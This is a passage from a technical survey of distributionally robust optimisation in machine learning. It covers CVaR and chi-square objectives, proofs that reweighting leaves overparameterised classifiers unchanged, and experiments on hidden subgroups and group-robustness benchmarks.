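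Recent work mostly extends the penalised or dual approach. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026) considers several robust objectives at once and shortens a gradient when it is too long, instead of giving every step the same length. It needs on the order of ε⁻² steps with batches of order ε⁻², so the total number of samples is again of order ε⁻⁴. It clips with a fixed factor of one half, whereas earlier clipping methods for a single objective, including one from 2025, set the amount of clipping from smoothness and noise constants that are unknown for real networks.

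*Differentially Private Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds privacy protection by clipping each example's contribution and adding random noise. It also holds the penalty fixed and reduces sampling noise by updating a running gradient estimate and refreshing it at regular intervals. *Lower- and upper-$C^2$ integrands* (2026) treats CVaR as a joint problem in the parameters and the threshold, within a theory of non-convex functions that may have kinks but stay on one side of a parabola at every point.

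### Top-k losses and adaptive sampling

Some methods close to CVaR are simpler to use. Kawaguchi and Lu's *Ordered SGD* (2019) replaces the average loss of a batch with the average of its q largest losses, which takes a one-line change in PyTorch. With q = 32 and a batch of 128, this is CVaR at α = 0.25 within the batch. Levy and colleagues point out that Ordered SGD is essentially their mini-batch estimator, although Kawaguchi and Lu presented it as a method for ordinary training and did not mention CVaR. Because α is q divided by the batch size, doubling the batch while keeping q = 32 halves α to 0.125 and changes the objective.

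In 2017, Fan and colleagues proposed the average top-k loss, which is the mean of the k largest losses in the whole training set and therefore exactly equals CVaR at α = k/N. They trained linear classifiers by stochastic descent on the dual, which avoids the bias of mini-batches.

Levy and colleagues compared dual descent with mini-batches on the digits, using batches of 500 for both. The two were about equally fast at α = 0.02, but dual descent fell further behind as α decreased to 0.0002, consistent with its α⁻² bound. At α = 0.0002, only about one batch in ten contains any example from the tail, so mini-batches can be the better choice even when most batches miss the tail.

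Another approach is to draw hard examples more often. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) treats CVaR as a game in which one player trains the model and the other learns which examples to sample. The sampler uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over subsets of the data. Curi and colleagues report good results on large convex and non-convex tasks. However, Levy and colleagues note that the version with a convergence guarantee is computationally intractable, and that the practical approximation has not been proved to converge to the CVaR solution.

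Levy and colleagues tested how such games scale, using their own variants, which keep one sampling weight per training example. On the digits these were faster than mini-batches, clearly so for the chi-square constraint, but on ImageNet they were much slower. The difference comes from the factor N in their bound, which stands in for the sum of squared losses. Once most examples have a loss near zero, the number of misclassified examples estimates that sum better than N does. That number was below 100 on the digits but above 100,000 on ImageNet.

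The games are also difficult to tune. The best step size for the sampling weights ranged from 0.003 to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ across four experiments. A step size that is too large usually leads to a poor solution instead of obvious divergence, so the common practice of lowering it until training is stable doesn't work.

*An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) presents a method for reducing the variance of the gradient estimates. This variance typically grows as CVaR averages over a smaller part of the tail, so algorithms that choose their sample size to control it need larger samples sooner than in ordinary training. Importance sampling draws tail events more often than they occur and reduces their weights to compensate.

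### The overhead compared with ordinary training

In 2020, Levy and colleagues believed their ImageNet run was the largest DRO problem solved so far, but it trained only a linear layer. Jin and colleagues trained a full network on the face images, with about a tenth as many training images. Levy and colleagues' timings compare DRO methods with one another, and Jin and colleagues' training curves compare ways of minimising the same robust objective, so neither comparison shows DRO's overhead relative to ERM.

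Per epoch, the mini-batch estimator needs the same forward and backward passes as ERM, and sorting a few thousand losses adds negligible work for a deep network. The overhead comes from the examples that get no weight, and it can be estimated roughly by counting a forward pass as one unit of computation and a backward pass as two. ERM then uses three units for each example that contributes to the gradient. If the program skips the backward pass for examples with no weight, CVaR at α = 0.02 needs 50 forward passes and one backward pass for each contributing example. That is 52 units, or about 17 times as much as ERM. At α = 0.1, the ratio is 4. Without skipping, the ratios are 50 and 10.

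These ratios apply when the number of tail examples limits progress. The overhead can be much smaller early in training, when many examples are still hard and a few of them give almost as good an update direction as a full batch.

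## Proofs that a robust objective can leave the classifier unchanged

A robust objective is only useful if it produces a different model than minimising the average loss would, and for classifiers it may not. If performance is measured by error rate, the worst-case error over all reweightings ranks classifiers in the same order as the average error. And if a model can fit every training example, training can produce the same model whatever weights the adversary picks.

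### When the loss is the error rate

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate e. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for divergence balls the robust loss is then an increasing function of e. All errors have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by treating one error differently from another. Spreading its weight evenly over the errors leaves the expected loss as it was, and never raises the divergence, because the divergence is convex. The adversary therefore only has to raise the total share of errors as far as it can, and the limits are the same as for any other group of examples:

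- CVaR at level α equals e/α, up to a maximum of 1.
- The chi-square robust loss equals e + √(2ρe(1 − e)), until this reaches 1.

| Error rate | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Chi-square constraint, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 12% | 1 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 |

As long as the robust loss is below 1, it rises and falls with the error rate, so the two objectives have the same minimisers. Once the robust loss reaches 1, the adversary can put all its weight on errors, and a higher error rate no longer increases the loss. This happens at an error rate of α for CVaR and 1/(1 + 2ρ) for chi-square. The most accurate classifier still minimises the robust loss, but much worse ones may too. With α = 0.0085, the share of blond men in the hair-colour dataset, the ERM model has a CVaR of 1 at an error rate of 5.2 per cent, as would a model that gets every image wrong.

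Because of this equivalence, a robust objective can rank a model higher even when it does worse on a hidden group. Suppose the group makes up a tenth of the data. Model A is wrong on 40 per cent of the group and never wrong elsewhere, so its overall error rate is 4 per cent. Model B is wrong on 5 per cent of examples throughout the data. Both robust objectives in the table rank A above B, although A's error rate on the group is eight times B's. For B, the adversary collects the scattered errors into an artificial subgroup in which half the predictions are wrong.

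The result also holds on a finite sample, so it applies to model selection. Hu and colleagues point out that someone who tunes a regulariser by the robust error rate on held-out data will choose the setting with the lowest ordinary error rate. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) restates the result for divergence balls and for CVaR, and shows that minimising a much wider range of criteria also minimises the error rate.

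### Surrogate losses and the most probable label

The error rate is flat almost everywhere, so it gives no gradient for training a network. Training instead uses a surrogate such as the logistic loss, which takes many different values, so the argument above does not apply. Hu and colleagues have two further results for this case.

One proof assumes that the modeller knows P0 exactly and that the model can be any function. Minimising the average of a common surrogate loss then gives the Bayes-optimal classifier, which predicts the most probable label for each input. Hu and colleagues prove that minimising the robust objective gives the same predictions wherever the worst-case distribution puts any weight, and that at least one of its solutions gives them for every input. The proof requires a differentiable divergence function and a surrogate that treats the classes symmetrically, as the logistic,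 hinge, exponential and cross-entropy losses do.

A single input whose label is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 shows why. ERM with the logarithmic loss assigns A probability 0.7. Label B then has the larger loss, so the adversary moves weight towards it. With a chi-square radius of 0.05, the adversary can raise the probability of B to about 0.44, and the model does best by assigning A probability 0.56. The adversary has no reason to make B more likely than A. If it did, the model would switch to predicting B, A would have the larger loss, and moving weight back to A would both raise the loss and reduce the divergence. The model therefore still predicts A, but with less confidence. Above a radius of about 0.095, the adversary can make both labels equally likely, and the best prediction is 0.5, which favours neither label.

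The other result covers limited models and finite data. Hu and colleagues show that any stationary point of the robust loss, where its gradient is zero, is also a stationary point of ERM with a "steeper" loss, one that penalises large losses more heavily than the original. For the chi-square objective, whose worst-case weights are proportional to (ℓ − η)₊, the steeper loss is (ℓ − η)₊²/2, with η fixed at its value at that point. For CVaR, it is (ℓ − η)₊. If the original loss is convex and the model is linear in its parameters, the stationary point is the global minimum of both problems.

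The steeper loss is itself a valid surrogate, meaning that with an unrestricted model class it again leads to the Bayes-optimal classifier, under the mild condition that an example exactly on the decision boundary still gets some weight. Under the logistic loss, such an example has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69, so η must be below 0.69. For CVaR, this amounts to the classifier getting less than a fraction α of the training examples wrong, which is also the condition for a robust error rate below 1.

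The stationary-point theorem is not enough to establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that DRO in classification merely replaces one surrogate loss with another that is more sensitive to outliers, and does more harm than good. Two valid surrogates must agree only when the model is unrestricted and the data are plentiful. A linear classifier, or a network trained on too little data, can have quite different decision boundaries under the two losses, and the boundary from the steeper loss might be better on some shifted distribution.

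They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.5, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. DRO had a higher test error than ERM on all eight, for example 15.2 against 14.3 per cent on a letter-recognition task and 30.8 against 25.2 per cent on satellite images. DRO did achieve the lowest robust surrogate loss, but because its test error was higher, its worst-case error rate over the same ball was no lower than ERM's. Chi-square balls gave similar results.

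### Why regression and probability estimates escape

In regression, the training loss is usually also the loss used to evaluate the model. The stationary-point theorem still holds, so robust regression is also ERM with a steeper loss, but here the modeller wants a steeper loss. Squared errors take many values, so the model with the lowest average loss need not have the lowest worst-case loss. Hu and colleagues warn that outliers can then dominate the fit.

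The same applies when a classifier's probabilities matter as well as its decisions. In the example above, the robust prediction of 0.56 for label A has a lower worst-case logarithmic loss than the ERM prediction of 0.7, although both lead to decision A. DRO could therefore benefit a forecaster judged by logarithmic loss but not one judged by the number of correct decisions. However, the robust probabilities are wrong for the original distribution.

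### An adversary with fewer options

The error-rate equivalence depends on an adversary that can give every example its own weight. Hu and colleagues therefore propose that all examples in a category share one weight. The modeller defines the categories, for instance by class or by where and when the data were collected. The adversary may change how common each category is, within a divergence ball, but not the mix of examples inside it. Unlike group DRO, which allows any mixture of the categories, this method allows only mixtures near the observed one.

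For a small chi-square radius, the structured worst case has the same form as the variance formula for individual losses:

average error + √(2ρ) × (standard deviation of the error rate across categories).

The ranking of models A and B from the hidden-group example now reverses. The categories are the group and everyone else. Model A's error rates are 40 per cent and zero, with a standard deviation of 0.12. At ρ = 1, where the formula is still exact for these numbers, its worst-case error is 0.04 + 1.41 × 0.12 ≈ 0.21. Model B has the same error rate in both categories, so its worst-case error stays at 0.05.

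In Hu and colleagues' experiments with classes as the categories, structured training lowered the structured worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets. On the letters dataset, it fell from 36.6 per cent under ERM to 22.5, while ordinary error rose from 14.3 to 19.3. On the satellite dataset, ordinary error rose by seven points and the worst case did not improve. These tests used the same categories and ball as training, so they show that the method can achieve its objective but give little evidence of how it handles a shift the modeller did not foresee.

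Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, restrict the adversary in another way, which needs no categories. The adversary can change how common each kind of input is, but not how the label depends on the input. They show that the worst case over subpopulations with a share of at least α is CVaR of the conditional expected loss E[ℓ | X], where X is the input, so the loss is averaged over possible labels before the tail is taken. If label noise makes a classifier wrong 5 per cent of the time at every input, ordinary CVaR of the zero-one loss at α = 0.1 is 0.50, because the adversary can select the misclassified examples. CVaR of the conditional expected loss is 0.05.

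Their example fits the model ŷ = θx with absolute loss. For 85 per cent of the data, x lies between 0 and 1 and y is x plus heavy noise. For the other 15 per cent, x lies between −1 and 0 and y is exactly −x. ERM gives θ = 1, with an average loss of 1 on the small group and 0.80 on the large one. Ordinary CVaR concentrates on the noisiest points of the large group, which no θ can predict. The covariate-only version concentrates on the small group and moves θ towards 0, where the two groups' losses are more similar. It therefore avoids the problem that unequal noise levels cause for the minimax solution.

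E[ℓ | X] is unknown when each input occurs only once, with one label. Several annotators could label every input, but the error then shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels per input or the number of inputs, whichever is smaller. Otherwise one has to assume that the conditional loss changes gradually with the input. Duchi and colleagues build this assumption into the objective by letting loss move from one training example to another, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them. A single high loss surrounded by low ones is spread out and disappears, but losses remain high in regions where they are consistently high. A smoothness setting controls the penalty. At one extreme the method is ERM, and at the other it is DRO with a separate weight for each example.

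The method needs a variable for every pair of examples, so a dataset of a million examples requires a trillion variables. For inputs with d dimensions, the guaranteed error shrinks at best like N^(−1/(d+1)), where N is the number of examples, so halving it at d = 50 takes 2⁵¹ times as much data. Duchi and colleagues suspect this rate is far too pessimistic. In a simulation with 50 dimensions, their method beat both ERM and ordinary DRO once it had more than about 1,000 examples.

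Fixing the relation between input and label doesn't always prevent the collapse. If the input fully determines the label, as it nearly does in many image tasks, the conditional error at each input is again either 0 or 1, and exact covariate-only CVaR equals ordinary CVaR. Any difference in such tasks comes from the smoothness requirement. When hidden variables such as income affect the label and differ between groups, the relation isn't fixed. Duchi and colleagues handle this by bounding how much the hidden variables can change the conditional expected loss. A bound of zero gives the covariate-only method, and a very large one gives the unrestricted adversary.

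### Models that can fit every example

A smaller adversary still works by reweighting examples, and for an overparameterised model the weights may not matter. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies every algorithm that gives each training example a weight at each step and then takes a gradient step on the weighted average loss. The weights must sum to one but may change from step to step. This class, called generalised reweighting, includes ERM, fixed importance weights, group DRO, and CVaR and chi-square training.

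For a linear model with more parameters than examples and the squared loss, the argument takes five steps:

1. The gradient for one example is its input vector multiplied by its current prediction error.
2. Each update therefore adds some combination of the N training inputs to θ. The weights change the proportions of the combination, but cannot introduce a new direction.
3. So the difference between θ and its starting value always lies in the space that the N inputs span.
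4. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one θ that is reachable in this way fits all N examples.
5. If the training loss goes to zero, θ must converge to that point, whatever the weights were.

Suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), with targets 1 and 3, and training starts from zero. The third parameter stays at zero because both inputs are zero there, so the only reachable solution is θ = (1, 2, 0). Training reaches it with equal weights and with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. If the model had only the first parameter, it couldn't fit both targets, and the parameter would be 2 with equal weights and 2.8 with the unequal ones.

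The argument assumes that the training loss reaches zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that it does if the learning rate is small and every example's weight converges to a positive limit. The chi-square penalty meets the condition on the weights when training succeeds, since the adversary's weights approach 1/N once all losses are far below λ. CVaR may not meet it, because at any moment most examples have zero weight and the examples with the highest losses keep changing. But the average loss is never above CVaR, so any algorithm that brings CVaR to zero also brings the average loss to zero, and steps 1 to 5 then apply.

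Once a model classifies every training example correctly, making its parameters θ larger always lowers the logistic loss, so there is no finite solution. θ grows without limit, and only its direction converges. Earlier work had shown that for fixed example weights this direction is the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why the weights don't affect this direction. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including an example three times, and duplicating an example doesn't change the max-margin boundary.

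The loss itself also shows this. Let z be the output in favour of the correct label. For large z the logistic loss is about e^(−z), so multiplying it by 10 is the same as reducing z by log 10 ≈ 2.3. That is a substantial change when z is 3, but hardly any when z is 300.

Zhai and colleagues extend this to changing weights, provided that no example's weight approaches zero. CVaR violates this condition, but a short calculation suggests the same outcome. For any uncertainty set that contains the training distribution, the robust loss is at most the largest loss and at least the average loss, which is at least 1/N of the largest. Minimising the robust loss over all parameter vectors of length at most R gives a margin (per unit of length) within about log(2N)/R of the widest possible, so the solution approaches the max-margin classifier as R grows. With a million examples, log(2N) is about 14.5,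 so the weights stop mattering only when every z is well above 15 and the losses are far below one millionth.

Zhai and colleagues showed how slow this convergence is by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of digits. With the squared loss, ERM, importance weighting and group DRO converged to the same parameters. With the logistic loss, the reweighted models' directions still differed from ERM's by about 0.06 after ten million epochs, by which time the losses had become too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

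### Wide networks and weak regularisation

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks. Such a network barely changes its parameters during training, so it behaves almost like a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output at its initial parameters. They prove that this approximation holds throughout training even when the weights on the training examples keep changing. With the squared loss, the predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network on any test input of length at most 1 eventually differ by at most order w^(−1/4), where w is the width of the layers, so multiplying the width by 16 halves the bound.

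The extension fails for the unregularised logistic loss because the parameters grow without limit. The network therefore moves far from its starting point, and the linear approximation is no longer accurate.

A common remedy is to add a penalty, (μ/2)‖θ − θ⁰‖², on the parameters' distance from their starting point θ⁰. This makes the solution depend on the weights, but only to the extent that it stops the model from fitting the data. For instance, if a training example with weight q and target 1 has a parameter to itself, then with squared loss and a start from zero, the fitted value is q/(q + μ). At μ = 0.001, weights of 0.1 and 0.5 give fitted values of 0.990 and 0.998. At μ = 0.5, they give 0.17 and 0.50.

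Zhai and colleagues prove this in general for wide networks. If the regularised model's training loss still ends below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order √ε, plus the term for width. The result for classification is considerably weaker, because it guarantees only that the network agrees with the linearised model's max-margin classifier at test points where that classifier's output exceeds a threshold of order 1/√(log(1/2ε)). Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.000001 lowers this threshold by less than half.

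### The assumptions and the replies to them

The table lists what the generalised reweighting theorems assume and what happens without each assumption.

| Assumption | Where the proofs use it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The training inputs, or the network's gradients at the start, are linearly independent, so the model can fit every example | All results | The weights decide which examples fit badly |
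| Training continues without early stopping | All results | Intermediate models depend on the weights |
| Regularisation is absent, or weak enough to leave the training loss near zero | All results | The final model depends on the weights |
| Each weight converges to a positive limit | Convergence of linear models; unregularised networks; regularised classification | Other arguments are necessary, as for CVaR |
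| The loss is squared or logistic | Regression and classification respectively | A different tail can change the limit |
| The model is linear or a very wide, fully connected network | All results | No theorem |
| The network has a smooth activation, equally wide layers and an output layer that starts at zero | Network results | No theorem, though unequal widths are easy to include |
| The learning rate is small | Convergence and network results | Training may not converge |
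| Both models start from the same point | Regression | The limits can differ even with equal weights |

The regularised network results also assume bounded gradients at the start of training, and all the network results hold with high probability over the random initial parameters. The smoothness condition excludes the ReLU activation because it has a kink at zero. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results for very wide networks may not apply well to networks that learn new features during training.

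The proofs assume that training fits the data almost perfectly, and early stopping and strong regularisation break that assumption. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed them to improve worst-group accuracy. Zhai and colleagues accept that this works on some easy tasks, but cite benchmark comparisons in which reweighting methods did not significantly beat ERM even with early stopping. This evidence is separate from the theorems, which don't cover models whose training is stopped early.

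Wang and colleagues replace the logistic loss with one whose tail falls like a power of z. If the tail is 1/z, a weight of 10 makes the loss 10/z, or 1/(z/10). The weight rescales z instead of shifting it, so its effect doesn't fade as z grows. They prove that gradient descent with this loss on linearly separable data converges to a direction that depends on the weights and gives heavily weighted examples larger margins.

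They also analyse a case where this improves accuracy. The data form two clusters, one per class, with many more dimensions than examples. The training set contains τ times as many examples of one class as of the other, while the test set is balanced. The max-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe. With the 1/z tail, the test error can go to zero as the dataset and the dimension grow, if the minority examples get a weight of about τ³. Ordinary importance weighting would use τ, so at an imbalance of 10 to 1 the weight is about 1,000 instead of 10.

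A rough calculation shows where the cube comes from. In so many dimensions the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so each example's margin depends almost entirely on its own contribution to θ. Minimising the sum of wᵢ/zᵢ for a fixed length of θ makes each margin proportional to the cube root of the example's weight. A minority example with weight τ³ therefore contributes τ times as much as a majority example, which exactly offsets the difference in numbers. The max-margin classifier gives all examples roughly the same margin, so the majority outweighs the minority by a factor of τ.

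Wang and colleagues then trained networks past perfect training accuracy, on photographs of cats and dogs with a 10 to 1 imbalance and on a small subset of the hair-colour data. With reweighting, networks trained on the new loss had test accuracy up to 9 points higher than those trained on cross-entropy. The weights were fixed and came from known classes or groups, so the experiments don't test CVaR or the chi-square objective. For the chi-square penalty with fixed λ, the new loss's tail should not change the limit, because the adversary's weights become equal as the losses vanish. CVaR and the hard constraint don't have this problem, since their weights depend only on the relative sizes of the losses.

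Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the classifier's outputs instead of the weights on training examples, so that smaller groups get larger margins. Multiplying the outputs by a group-specific factor changes the classifier that training converges to, but adding a constant doesn't, for the same reason that reweighting doesn't. They also suggest using more training data or a better starting point, such as a pretrained model, because in their theorems the final model depends on these and not on the example weights.

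A model that cannot fit all its data needs none of these changes, because some errors must remain and the weights determine which ones, just as they determined whether the single parameter was 2 or 2.8 in the earlier example. Even a model with many parameters may be unable to fit all its data. If two identical inputs have different labels, for example, no model can fit both, and the theorems' assumption of linear independence fails.

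## Experiments with hidden subgroups and mislabelled data

Even when the adversary's weights change the classifier, the theorems do not show whether the change helps the groups people care about. Researchers have tested this by withholding known group labels from the training objective and then measuring how well the model performs on each group.

### Simulations, typed digits and dog breeds

Duchi and Namkoong first simulated a labelling rule that changes after training. They drew 100 points in five dimensions, labelled each according to which side of a plane it lay on, and flipped each label with probability 0.1. They then trained linear classifiers with ERM and with robust objectives at ρ = 0.5, for exponents k of 1.5, 2 (chi-square) and 4. For testing, they rotated the plane by up to 180 degrees and drew 100,000 new points at each angle. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation,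 but the ranking reversed as the angle grew, and k = 1.5, which gives the strongest protection, did best at large angles.

These results use the hinge loss, which for a wrong prediction grows with the size of the model's output. A model that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of 1 on every example, which is lower than a confident model's average loss once most labels have reversed. So the robust models may have had lower losses at large angles partly because their outputs were smaller, and not because they classified more points correctly.

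In a regression simulation with 2,000 points, one slope differed for the 5 per cent of points with the largest values of one input. Larger uncertainty-set radii lowered the 90th percentile of the loss and raised the average slightly. Another simulation had a hidden minority that made up 10 per cent of the data. The robust models' losses on the minority were between those of ERM and those of an estimator that knew the groups.

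In their first test on real images, they replaced up to 10 per cent of the 60,000 handwritten MNIST training digits with typed ones and tested on both kinds. They took features from LeNet, a small convolutional network, and applied robust training only to a linear classifier on top of them. They chose the limit on the size of the classifier's parameters by cross-validation for ERM and used the same limit for chi-square DRO. They plotted the results for five radii instead of selecting one on validation data. At ρ = 50, the ball fully covers any group that makes up at least 1/101 of the data. A share of 1 per cent is just above this threshold, and the largest share in the table below is far above it.

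| Typed share of training data | All typed digits: ERM | ρ = 50 | Typed 9s: ERM | ρ = 50 | Typed 6s: ERM | ρ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 | 35.63 | 38.39 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 | 21.06 | 14.27 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 | 7.97 | 7.97 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 | 1.77 | 0.39 |

*Test error in per cent.*

When typed digits made up 1 per cent of the training data, DRO nearly halved the error on typed 9s but left the error on typed 6s unchanged. The error on handwritten digits stayed below 1 per cent and rose by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The largest relative gain came when typed digits made up 10 per cent of the training data, the highest proportion tested. Results were mixed when the training data contained no typed digits for DRO to reweight.

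In the crime experiment, Duchi and Namkoong named no groups and looked only at the tail of the loss. They predicted violent crime rates in 2,118 communities from 122 attributes, using a linear model, the absolute loss and 50 random splits into 1,800 training and 318 test communities. The baselines were lasso, ridge and elastic net, three standard ways of keeping a linear model's coefficients small. Chi-square DRO's median loss was similar to theirs or slightly higher, and its maximum loss was much smaller. As ρ rose from 0.001 to 10, the median increased slowly and the maximum fell.

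Duchi and Namkoong's last task was to recognise 120 dog breeds from 100 training photographs of each. They trained a separate linear classifier for each breed against all others, using hand-designed image features, and counted a prediction as correct if the true breed was among the five highest scores. On the hardest breed for each model, accuracy was 17 per cent with DRO and 3 per cent with ERM. Average accuracy was also higher with DRO, at 38 per cent against 28, although ERM targets the average. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO reduced overfitting. Class imbalance may also have contributed. Each classifier was trained on 119 photographs of other breeds for every photograph of its own, and DRO partly corrects this by raising the weight of hard examples. In either case, the experiment provides little evidence about protecting hidden groups at the expense of the average.

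### The digits again, and ImageNet

Levy and colleagues timed their methods on a repeat of the digits experiment in which typed digits made up 1 per cent of the training data. They trained the feature network on handwritten digits only. They tested on 8,000 typed images as well as the usual handwritten ones, and treated the handwritten and typed versions of each digit as separate subgroups. The models usually did worst on the typed 9s. On ImageNet, which has no hidden groups of this kind, they looked at the ten classes on which each model did worst.

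The ERM baseline was stronger than in the earlier experiment. Levy and colleagues tuned its regularisation for the worst subgroup, once for loss and once for accuracy. The table shows the changes from this baseline under CVaR and the two chi-square objectives.

| | Digits | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the worst subgroup or ten worst classes | 17.5% to 27% lower | 5.6% to 9% lower |
| Accuracy there | slightly higher | about 4 points higher |
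| Average loss | slightly higher | up to 10% higher |
| Average accuracy | no visible change | about 1 point lower |

The accuracy gain on digits is much smaller than Duchi and Namkoong's, whose model made about half as many errors on typed 9s. One possible reason is the better-tuned baseline. Another is the size of the uncertainty set. At ρ = 1, the adversary can raise the share of typed digits from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and with CVaR at α = 0.02 it can raise the share to 50 per cent, whereas ρ = 50 allows 100 per cent. Levy and colleagues point to the result that ranking classifiers by robust error rate gives the same order as ranking them by average error rate, which would explain why the loss improved more than the accuracy. The lower loss is still useful to people who rely on the predicted probabilities.

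Batches of ten examples gave digit results closer to ERM's, as the bias of small batches would suggest.

Levy and colleagues trained without subgroup labels but used validation data with those labels to choose α, ρ and λ. They expect that methods which target the labelled groups directly would do even better.

### When badly served users leave

In these experiments, the model's performance does not affect the training data. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) instead studies a service that is retrained on its own users' data. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it. The next model is then trained on fewer recordings of that accent and may work even worse for the speakers who remain.

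In their model, group k has mₖ users in one round and

mₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

in the next. Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and bₖ is the number of new users. The service doesn't know who belongs to which group, or how many groups there are.

ERM can turn a fair model into an unfair one under these dynamics. Suppose two groups are the same size, every data point is −1 in the first group and 1 in the second, and the model is a single number θ with squared loss. ERM gives θ = 0, so both groups have a loss of 1. If ν(R) = e^(−R), both keep 37 per cent of their users. Now suppose chance gives the second group slightly more users. ERM moves θ towards 1, which lowers that group's loss and raises the other's, and in the next round the difference in size is 3/e ≈ 1.10 times as large. The difference keeps growing until θ is practically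 1. The first group then has a loss of 4 and keeps fewer than 2 per cent of its users each round.

With the absolute loss this happens faster, because ERM then picks the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the group sizes differ, and no retention function can stabilise it.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising the chi-square robust loss in every round, with a radius that covers any group above a chosen smallest share. If the robust loss is low enough in one round, every group keeps enough users to stay above that share, so the same radius still covers it in the next. For example, if new users are split evenly between two groups, no group ever keeps more than 90 per cent of its users, and the smallest permitted share is 20 per cent, then the loss must be low enough for each group to keep at least 75 per cent. Hashimoto and colleagues admit that this condition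 is hard to verify in practice. Their radius is also larger than necessary. For a smallest share of 20 per cent, it corresponds to ρ = 8 in this report's notation, but ρ = 2 is enough.

One simulation had two groups of 1,000 users each. A single linear classifier could serve both groups well, but the best classifier for either group was right only half the time on the other. With ERM, the minority group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. With chi-square DRO, it stayed at about 80 per cent, and it was still 75 per cent when the minority made up only 1 per cent of users.

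For the second test, Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple autocomplete models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. They used five mixtures of the two dialects and trained one model with ERM and one with DRO on each. Paid workers then each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one model, rated the model from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. Fifty workers tested each combination of model and dialect, for a total of 1,000 workers.

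Hashimoto and colleagues used the answers to estimate how satisfaction and retention depend on the mix of dialects, then simulated repeated retraining with these estimates. DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with slightly lower values for the majority. The ratings are real, but nobody observed users leaving over several rounds, and the experimenters assigned dialects to workers whether or not they spoke them. The minority group ended up more satisfied than the majority, apparently because workers particularly liked having slang completed. This suggests that the training loss was an imperfect measure of what users wanted.

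Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions. The high-loss subgroup that the adversary constructs may differ from the groups known to suffer discrimination, and the method cannot enforce fairness towards a particular group.

### Benchmarks with labelled groups

Later work has mostly used four datasets in which some feature predicts the label correctly for most examples but wrongly for a minority. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, where the label is hair colour, few blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the label is whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and contradictions often contain words such as "never". In CivilComments, the label is whether an online comment is toxic, and toxic comments mention some demographic groups more often than others.

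Group DRO is the benchmark on these tasks because it uses the group labels during training. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that it did not work at first because large networks fitted every training example. The training loss vanished in every group, so the objective had nothing left to improve, and the failures appeared only on test data. When they penalised large parameters much more strongly, or stopped training early, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI and kept average accuracy high.

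Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, also notes that group DRO can overfit small groups. His alternative trains the features on one part of the data and retrains the final classification layer on another. The features weren't trained on the second part, so losses there better indicate how each group will fare on new data. The method compared favourably with group DRO on benchmark image and text tasks.

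CVaR and chi-square training need no group labels. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) compared them with ERM on CelebA, using an 18-layer image network, and on CivilComments, using the language model BERT. They defined 16 overlapping groups for each dataset and ran every method ten times on CelebA and five times on CivilComments.

| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
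|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 92.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 82.8 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 89.1 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| Chi-square | 83.9 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 90.1 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |

*Test accuracy in per cent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the worst group.*

On CelebA, both objectives considerably improved accuracy on the worst group but greatly reduced average accuracy. CVaR lowered the average by about 12 points, or some 1,220 more errors in 10,000 images. If the worst group is also the smallest, at about 0.8 per cent of the data, it has 80 of those images and gains ten correct answers. On CivilComments, average accuracy fell by two to three points, and the worst group's accuracy changed by no more than chance would explain.

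These conditions also favour DRO, because Zhai and colleagues used group labels for validation. They saved each model at the end of every epoch (more often on CivilComments), kept the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and chose α in the same way. They also tried to select models without group labels, for instance by keeping the one with the lowest CVaR, but found no satisfactory method and left the question open.

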